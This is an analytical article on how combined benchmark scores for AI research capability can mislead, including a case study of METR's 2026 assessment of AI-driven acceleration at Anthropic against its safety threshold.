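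Lupidi and colleagues published their results both with and without the logarithm. Across all 14 agents and 20 tasks, the average score is 0.21 with the logarithm and 0.33 without it. The logarithm also widens the gap between agents with a "greedy" scaffold, which repeatedly improves the best solution found so far, and agents with ReAct, a scaffold that works through one line of attempts. With the logarithm, the greedy agents averaged 0.33 and the ReAct agents 0.24, a 35% advantage for the greedy scaffold. Without it, the averages were 0.47 and 0.43, a 9% advantage.

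There is a good argument for using a logarithmic scale when errors are serious and frequent. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% matters a great deal in software that runs a million times a day. For an experiment that a researcher runs once and checks by hand, a linear scale probably reflects the value of the improvement better.

The moving zero point, set by the worst result on each task, is harder to defend. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used the same score to test a component that predicts which of an agent's candidate solutions is worth running. Their agent averaged 0.684 without the component and 0.729 with the best version of it. These two averages are comparable if they share the same zero points. Comparing either with the 0.40 of the best agent in the original AIRS-Bench results would also require the worst result on every task to be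 the same. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the zero point before testing, as RE-Bench does with its starting solutions.

### Which tests enter, and how often

Giving every test equal weight is still a choice of weights, because skills with more tests count for more. To build AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues started with about 100 tasks, mostly found through public leaderboards. They then used search algorithms to pick 20 tasks on which each agent's average score was within 0.02 of its average on the full pool. The smaller set is therefore a good substitute for the full pool, at least for the agents used to choose it. But the selection also preserved the pool's mix of subjects. Tasks on molecules and proteins make up 25% of AIRS-Bench and code tasks 10%, which is a poor balance for measuring how well a system can help build language models.

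Four of the 20 tasks involve predicting different properties of molecules from the same dataset, QM9. An agent that finds a good method for one can probably reuse much of it on the others, so weighting all tasks equally partly counts the same skill four times. These four tasks are a fifth of the benchmark but account for 29% of the normalised points agents earned with the logarithm and 37% without it.

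HELM, a widely used suite for testing language models, has the same problem with its metrics. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used six of them. Four measure whether an answer is correct and differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting variation they accept. The other two measure running time and output length. If each metric has one vote, correctness has four of the six votes.

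The usual fix is to average similar tests first and then combine the group averages, so the four QM9 tasks would count as one. Repeated tests still help because they make the group's average less noisy. But grouping tests takes judgement, and an evaluator who groups them after seeing the results can pick the grouping that favours a particular system.

### Bottlenecks

Averages also hide how the parts of a research project depend on one another. Suppose a project has four stages that each take a quarter of the time, and AI speeds them up by factors of 20, 10, 2 and 1. The mean speed-up is 8.25×. The project's actual speed-up is

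4 / (1/20 + 1/10 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 2.4

The formula is the harmonic mean of the four factors, which is Amdahl's law with four parts instead of two. It is the right average when a project needs a fixed amount of every stage.

The choice of average matters even more for deciding what to improve next. The table compares doubling the speed of the fastest stage with doubling the speed of the slowest.

| Rule | Now | Fastest stage doubled (20× to 40×) | Slowest stage doubled (1× to 2×) |
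|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.25 | 13.25 | 8.5 |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Harmonic mean (the whole project) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the speed of the fastest stage adds 5 points to the arithmetic mean but barely speeds up the project. The geometric mean rises by the same amount whichever stage is doubled. The minimum tracks the slowest stage, which is the right one to improve, but it would stay at 1 even if the second and third stages became a hundred times faster. It is more useful when one weak skill is enough to rule a system out, for example when the system can't be trusted to report its own failed runs.

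### When people change what they do

The harmonic mean assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. In practice, when AI makes one activity cheap, they tend to do more of it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of the resulting gain in productivity, or "uplift":

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could get through the work they did before AI.
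- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If she still spends half the day on each activity, she writes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between these two figures. For example, if the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises by 41%.

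The gap between the three uplifts widens quickly as the speed-ups become more uneven. If a pull request drops from five hours to one while a document still takes an hour, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

The same reasoning gives three different uplifts for the four-stage project if the team keeps spending a quarter of its time on each stage and values its output as the geometric mean of the work done at each one. The uplift on old tasks is the harmonic mean, 2.4×, and the uplift on new tasks is the arithmetic mean, 8.25×. The uplift in value is the geometric mean, 4.5×, so the 8.25× figure overstates how much more the research is worth.

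How far the value rises above 2.4× depends on whether more output from one stage can make up for less from another. A team that can run ten times as many experiments might compensate for mediocre ideas by testing more of them. But if interpreting results is the slow stage, the extra experiments will mostly wait to be interpreted. We can't tell from benchmark scores which will happen, because they don't show how a research team reorganises its work.

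The gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value is greatest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them much quicker. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app might have taken him months before, but he hadn't built any, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. In such cases, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount. An AI company whose agents run thousands of experiments that nobody would previously have paid for could likewise overstate how much research work they have saved.

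A related error comes from applying the speed-up from a few selected tasks to a whole category. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks in O\*NET, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from requests that people chose to give to Claude. A translator may save that much time on the passages she gives it and far less on the rest of her work. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though weighting by old tasks would normally make it too low.

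METR's ordering of the three uplifts assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. Cunningham and Whitfill's proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, they may move towards the wrong tasks, and the order could even reverse. Surveys don't solve this problem. When METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

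### Ranking systems by votes

The evaluator can avoid the problem of units by ranking the systems on each test, then averaging each system's ranks or counting how often it beats the others. P and Q would tie, since each wins one test. Double counting affects ranks as well, because adding a second code-speed test that P also wins would put P ahead by two tests to one.

Ranks also have a problem of their own. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tests as voters and AI models as candidates, and show that a new candidate can change the order of the existing ones. In their example, three systems take nine tests, and then a fourth system, D, joins them:

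| Number of tests | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie for first place, each winning 10 of 18 head-to-head comparisons. With D, B wins 19 of 27 and A wins 16. Adding D doesn't change the order of A, B and C on any test. B leads only because it beats D on all nine tests, while A beats D on six.

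This happens with real data too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on questions about world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, running time and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all the others but fairly quick. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. The models are old, but the arithmetic would be the same for new ones.

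A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why no clever rule removes every such problem. Suppose there are at least three systems, and the tests could rank them in any order. An evaluator might want a rule that always produces a consistent overall ranking and meets three further conditions:

- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.
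- No single test always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this. Average rank breaks the second condition, as the examples show. Majority voting between each pair of systems satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. On questions about formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. No ranking can match all three of these results, because they form a cycle.

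Arrow's theorem is less of a problem in practice because real tests don't rank systems in every possible order. Gordienko and colleagues checked nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and pairwise majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them. A consistent ranking is guaranteed if the number of metrics is odd and the models can be arranged on a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. A model in the middle can then win every pairwise vote even if it is not the best on most of the metrics.

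However, the consistency depended on what the metrics measured. The majority ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but it was consistent in 81% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Zhang and Hardt found the same pattern across 18 benchmarks. The more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. Combined rankings are therefore most stable when the tests are so similar that one of them would nearly suffice. Evaluators of AI R&D capability need tests of different skills, so their combined rankings will tend to be less stable.

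Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a benchmark that combines scores instead of ranks, but this trade-off still does. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a benchmark's tasks with random ones. This shouldn't change which model is better on a task, but it pushes the models' scores closer together, which reduces the task's influence on the average. The overall order of the models changed substantially as a result.

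### What a headline figure encourages

Once a figure attracts attention, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. In the four-stage example, doubling the speed of the fastest stage adds 5 points to the arithmetic mean, while doubling the speed of the slowest adds only a quarter of a point, even though it does far more for research. Zhang and Hardt point out that averages of benchmark scores have the same bias, because progress on an easy test counts as much as equal progress on a hard one.

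A headline figure may also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's time horizons, notes that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were mostly between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. A developer that trained heavily on similar tasks could in principle have raised its horizon without improving much at anything else. The post also suggests, mostly from anecdotes, that the chart has influenced investment decisions. This doesn't show that any developer manipulated the figure, and METR fits its curve to all its tasks, including shorter and longer ones, so the horizon doesn't depend only on those 14.

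Publishing separate scores makes this kind of optimisation easier to spot, because readers can see when an improvement is narrow. It doesn't prevent the optimisation, since a developer can still choose which scores to advertise. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly helps whether the scores are published separately or combined. A combined score can also encourage useful work if it tracks the bottleneck. Under the harmonic mean, the score of the developer that improved the slowest stage would rise about 28 times as much as the other developer's.

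### When a weighted total is sound

Anyone choosing one system must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a published formula is easier to check than an unstated judgement. A combined score makes sense when the evaluator can state its purpose and derive the weights from that purpose.

Suppose a research group spends $10,000 a month running training code and has 20 papers to replicate. Each successful replication saves it $1,000 in staff time. An 8× speed-up cuts the computing bill by seven eighths, and a 2× speed-up cuts it by half. If P and Q perform as well on the group's own work as they did on the tests, and cost the same to use, the monthly savings are:

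| System | Computing | Replication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $8,750 | 4 × $1,000 = $4,000 | $12,750 |
| Q | $5,000 | 12 × $1,000 = $12,000 | **$17,000** |

Both tests now use the same unit, which is meaningful to the people making the decision. The calculation has no reference system whose choice could reverse the result, and adding a third system changes neither total. P's large lead on speed is worth less than it seems, because going from 2× to 8× saves less money than going from 1× to 2×.

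The weights are estimates, so the group should check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If a replication is worth $1,000, P becomes the better choice once the computing bill exceeds about $21,300 a month. If a replication is worth only $500, that threshold falls to about $10,700, which is close to the group's actual bill. Q is therefore a safe choice if the $1,000 estimate is roughly right, so the group should check that estimate first.

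The scores are also uncertain. Gordienko and colleagues took cases where the original ranking was consistent, drew new random samples of the benchmark's questions, and repeated the ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Hardt's research group, Social Foundations of Computation, lets evaluators test how much a benchmark's ranking moves when they add weak models or make other irrelevant changes.

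If different reasonable weights produce different winners, a shortlist represents the results more accurately than a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest finding the smallest group of systems in which every member beats every system outside it, then choosing from that group by whatever matters most for the application. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, 40 had a consistent majority ranking and another 21 had a single system that beat all the others. The method narrowed the choice in 18 of the remaining 19.

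## A single index in a safety decision: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has used a summary figure in assessing whether AI has sped up the company's own research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. This is a more serious question than which of two systems a research group should choose, because a group that picks the weaker one loses some money and can switch later.

### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Its threshold for AI R&D is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI and measured against the pace before AI assistance. If AI systems greatly sped up AI development, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly, according to a METR text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

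Because this threshold concerns acceleration, a capability test can show that a company is well short of it but not that the company has crossed it. For example, a model that can't get a training script to run isn't doubling the pace of research. Once models pass the tests, the results no longer show that the company is short of the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

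Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. The LessWrong user wunan describes an Anthropic system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) in which heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2× and a mean of over 3×. For Claude Mythos Preview, the reported gain was 4×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this could mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to swap it for technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it also objected to the staff survey's sample size and to its coarse questions and their framing.

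### Anthropic's version of the index

That left trends in benchmark scores. Anthropic calculates a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, from its own test results, including results for models it has never released. The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so a score of 160 on AECI isn't equivalent to 160 on Epoch's index.

Anthropic and METR use AECI to compare rates of progress. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress was 1.9 times as fast. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, because the unit cancels out.

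However, the ratio depends on whether a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Suppose another equally plausible way of modelling task difficulty compresses the upper part of the scale, so that the 19 points become 11. The acceleration would fall from 1.9× to 1.1×, even though every model's test scores stayed the same. AECI has no natural unit, such as hours or dollars, that could be used to determine which version is right.

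### What Anthropic reported before METR's assessment

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than 2×. It was less definite in a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2×, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97×.

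The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Less than 2" was true of the central estimate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

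In the autumn, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7×, according to the newsletter thezvi. The Opus 5.5 figure is a minimum, so it does not rule out 2×. The two cards and the August report don't form a trend, because their estimates don't all rest on the same models and measures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's later figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

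### METR's assessment

METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so the scores are Anthropic's own measurements.

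METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited the claim to well-specified tasks and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×.

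The right-hand column of the table converts each estimate into the months of earlier progress that a year would bring at that pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator in the private August report, calculated by METR | 1.97× | 24 months |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5× | At least 18 months |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7× | 20 months |
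| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| METR's alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1× to 2.9× | 13 to 35 months |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4× | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3× or 3× possible) | 24 months (16 or 36 possible) |

The confidence interval is misleading on its own. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. METR's range of 1.1× to 2.9× comes from varying the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This wider range is a better guide to what AECI can establish. Given that range, a slowdown is unlikely, but AECI can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2×.

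The result of 1.4× with all developers' models included also casts doubt on the headline figure. METR offers two explanations. The main analysis may understate the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and favour the lower figure. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including those models could distort the scale and the higher figure would be more trustworthy. Testing models on new tasks that no developer had seen would help to decide between these explanations, since tuned models should do worse on them than their index scores predict.

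### Whether the faster pace will last

The threshold requires a *sustained* doubling, and a single large improvement can look like one. Suppose Anthropic's models stood at 150 points in October 2025, after gaining 10 points a year. In one scenario, progress speeds up permanently to 19 points a year. In the other, it continues at 10 points a year, but one unusually good model adds another 9 points in April 2026. Both scenarios reach 169 points in October 2026, an acceleration of 1.9× for the year. But by October 2027, the first has reached 188 points and the second only 179.

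The scores of models that come after the jump show whether progress sped up permanently or jumped only once. Between April and October 2026, scores would rise by 9.5 points in the first case but by only 5 in the second. The unreleased models matter so much because, as thezvi points out, one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

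The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR found that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But the three models span only a few months, and the two scenarios in the example differ by 4.5 points over half a year. An error of a few points in one model's score could make the wrong scenario seem more likely.

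Including unreleased models also requires consistent dates. METR had the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which can be used for both released and unreleased models. Mixing these dates with public release dates would bias the result. If two models 19 points apart were released 12 months apart, but the later one was in use inside the company two months before its release, mixing the dates would shorten the gap to 10 months. The apparent rate of improvement would rise from 19 to 22.8 points a year, and the apparent acceleration from 1.9× to 2.3×.

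The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's models gained 10 points a year in that period but 13 would have been normal, a rise to 19 points a year is about 1.5× the normal pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison with a longer baseline, which found that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. That agrees with the headline figure but has the same weakness, because both baselines fall within the period that may have been slow.

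### From benchmark scores to research

AECI mostly reflects tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. AI agents have so far done much worse at open-ended research than at tasks with a fixed target, and a company could double its pace on fixed-target tasks without getting much better at open-ended research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale, where the newest models are, harder to measure.

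AECI could also understate the models' real-world effects. METR saw evidence that the index had at times risen more slowly than those effects, and that some growth rates had increased again recently. A model that becomes slightly more reliable may gain only a few points on the index but become useful for jobs that nobody would have given it before.

METR's other evidence was most useful for investigating the causes of the acceleration, which AECI can't identify. From the compute records, METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not behind it. That ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance, but not the only one. In an interview, one researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more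 of them.

METR also heard that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI doing research on its own. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. A count of merged code or a rising index would look much the same in either case. The difference matters for safety because researchers who use AI as an assistant still see the work and can stop it.

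In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls very little weight. Even accurate answers would have added little because, by Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up also depends on how much of the research process AI accelerates. If AI makes 25% of the process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by 1.3×. At 55% the speed-up is 2×, and at 73% it is 3×. A 12× gain is therefore compatible with METR's entire range.

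METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as more information arrived. thezvi treats the absence of clear bottlenecks as part of the case that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. METR's finding doesn't establish that there are none, because a team that revised its view so often could easily have missed one.

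### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even a lasting doubling crosses the threshold only if AI caused it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share either.

If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, there are two reasonable ways to calculate AI's effect:

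- **Compared with the old pace:** AI adds 0.8 to an old pace of 1, so on its own it would have raised the pace to 1.8×.
- **Compared with today's pace without AI:** the other factors would have raised the pace to 1.2×, and AI raises it from there to 2×. That makes progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Neither result reaches 2. For AI's effect to reach 2×, the total pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one by the first calculation and 2.67 times by the second. METR's range includes both figures, so Anthropic could still have reached the threshold. But "progress has doubled" and "AI has doubled progress" are separate claims, and on METR's central figures only the first is true.

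The choice between the two calculations also matters. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August report as comparing the company's research with how fast it would go without AI, which is the second calculation. A threshold based on the pace before AI assistance fits the first calculation better. At a total pace of 2.4×, the two calculations would put the company on opposite sides of the threshold. A policy that depends on a factor of 2 should therefore also state the formula.

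### The July models and the replies to METR

In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Anthropic could have reported the threshold as possibly crossed and still argued that the risk was low.

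Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, according to thezvi. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The public figures alone can't support a conclusion that strong, because AI's share is uncertain. The unpublished evidence might justify it, but outsiders can't check.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations,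 so a second team might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

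The roadmap argument is a reasonable case for withholding details of training methods, but a weaker one for withholding the evidence from everyone outside the company except METR. A second group of evaluators could study the same private data under the same confidentiality rules and publish only its own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share. Readers would need to rely less on METR's judgement if the two groups agreed, and if they disagreed, the size of the gap would be informative without showing competitors how to copy Anthropic's methods.

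ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, that analysis would have to define AI's share of the acceleration, specify how long a doubling must last to count as sustained, and include AECI results for the models that followed Mythos.

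## Comparing systems tested under different setups

Anthropic's index compares models that a single company tested. Comparisons of models from different developers usually combine results from different scaffolds, tools and budgets, and a difference in any of these can determine which model scores higher.

PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch, produced opposite rankings under two scaffolds in 2025. Starace and colleagues first used a basic scaffold, which lets the model declare the work finished and stop. They then used an iterative scaffold, which prompts the model to proceed in small steps and keeps it working until time runs out.

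| Scaffold and time per paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, up to 12 hours | **21.0%** | 13.2% |
| Iterative, 12 hours | 16.1% | **24.4%** |
| Iterative, 36 hours | Not tested | 26.0% |

Under the basic scaffold, o1 often stopped early and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely did, so the rule against stopping mostly helped o1. The new prompts also seem to have helped o1 and hurt Claude. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude could lead again with the basic prompts and no option to stop. Neither ranking shows which model is better at replicating papers, because the first two rows give scores for four different systems, each a model combined with a scaffold. Changing the scaffold added 11.2 points to o1's score, seven times as much as tripling its time did.

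### Scaffold effects on other benchmarks

The choice of scaffold already had a large effect with the models of 2024. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o on 75 Kaggle competitions with three scaffolds. The model won medals in 8.7% of them with AIDE, which is built for Kaggle, but only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are general-purpose. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements, while the other two often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

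*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports several scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code behind published papers. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark developers' own scaffold, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The developers then checked the failures by hand. They accepted answers to eight tasks that the automatic grading had wrongly rejected, and dropped one task because its data was no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95% with no change of scaffold.

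The same post gives results for three other Claude models. The costs below come from the *Claude Code* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which the same team runs. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, these costs don't include discounts for reusing cached text.

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code | Cost with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | $332 |
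| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | $68 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | $87 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | $66 |

Opus 4.1 ranked first of the four models with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. With only 45 tasks, gaps of about ten points could be luck, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise is too large to be. The post suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither idea explains why the older Sonnet 4 also seems to have gained 14 points.

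The effect also appears outside AI research. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with a specialised scaffold and a general-purpose one on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software engineering tasks. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### The rest of the setup

The same model name can refer to different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could also serve versions of a model compressed to different degrees under one name. Evaluators therefore need to record the provider, the dated version and the reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. More effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, so readers can't assume that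 the highest setting gives the highest score.

A system with a better search engine can score higher without being more capable. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific research from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), therefore supplies standard tools. Its search tool returns only papers from before a cut-off date, so later papers can't give away the answers. Developers may use their own tools, but the leaderboard then labels the system as using a custom interface or fully custom tools.

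Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how the time allowed, the hardware and the number of attempts affect MLE-bench results. All of these runs used AIDE.

| Change to the setup | Model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours per competition instead of 24 | GPT-4o | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| No GPU instead of one | GPT-4o | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Two GPUs instead of one | GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.2% |
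| Best of eight attempts instead of one | o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% |

The differences between the GPU setups are within the margin of error. The evaluators read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Extra resources only help a system that uses them, so a report should state both the resources allowed and the resources used. Hours are also an unreliable unit, because a model gets less working time if its provider limits requests or has slow servers.

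Systems can rank differently by tokens used than by money spent. Bragg and colleagues tested two weaker models whose tokens cost between 3 and 25 times less than those of the stronger ones. In a ReAct scaffold, the weaker models often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and ended up twice as expensive. Prices also change. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, so a dollar cost is hard to interpret without the date of the price list. AstaBench calculates all its costs from one frozen list and updates every result whenever the list changes.

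Safeguards can lower a system's score or remove it from the comparison. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to include Gemini 1.5 Pro in MLE-bench, but gave up because a filter against reciting existing text kept blocking its output. Suppose a filter blocks 10 tasks out of 100 and the system solves 60 of the other 90. Its score is 60% if blocked tasks count as failures and 67% if the evaluators leave them out. A customer who will use the system with its filters on needs the 60% figure. To judge what the model could do if the filters failed, a developer has to run the tests again with the filters off.

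The setup also affects the human baseline. On PaperBench, the human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's score is an average over three runs. A matched comparison would use either the best of three or the average for both. The human hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so 48 recorded hours can mean much less than 48 hours of human work.

### One attempt or the best of several

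If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system that solves a task on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. A developer could therefore roughly quadruple the system's headline score by reporting the best of eight attempts, without improving the system.

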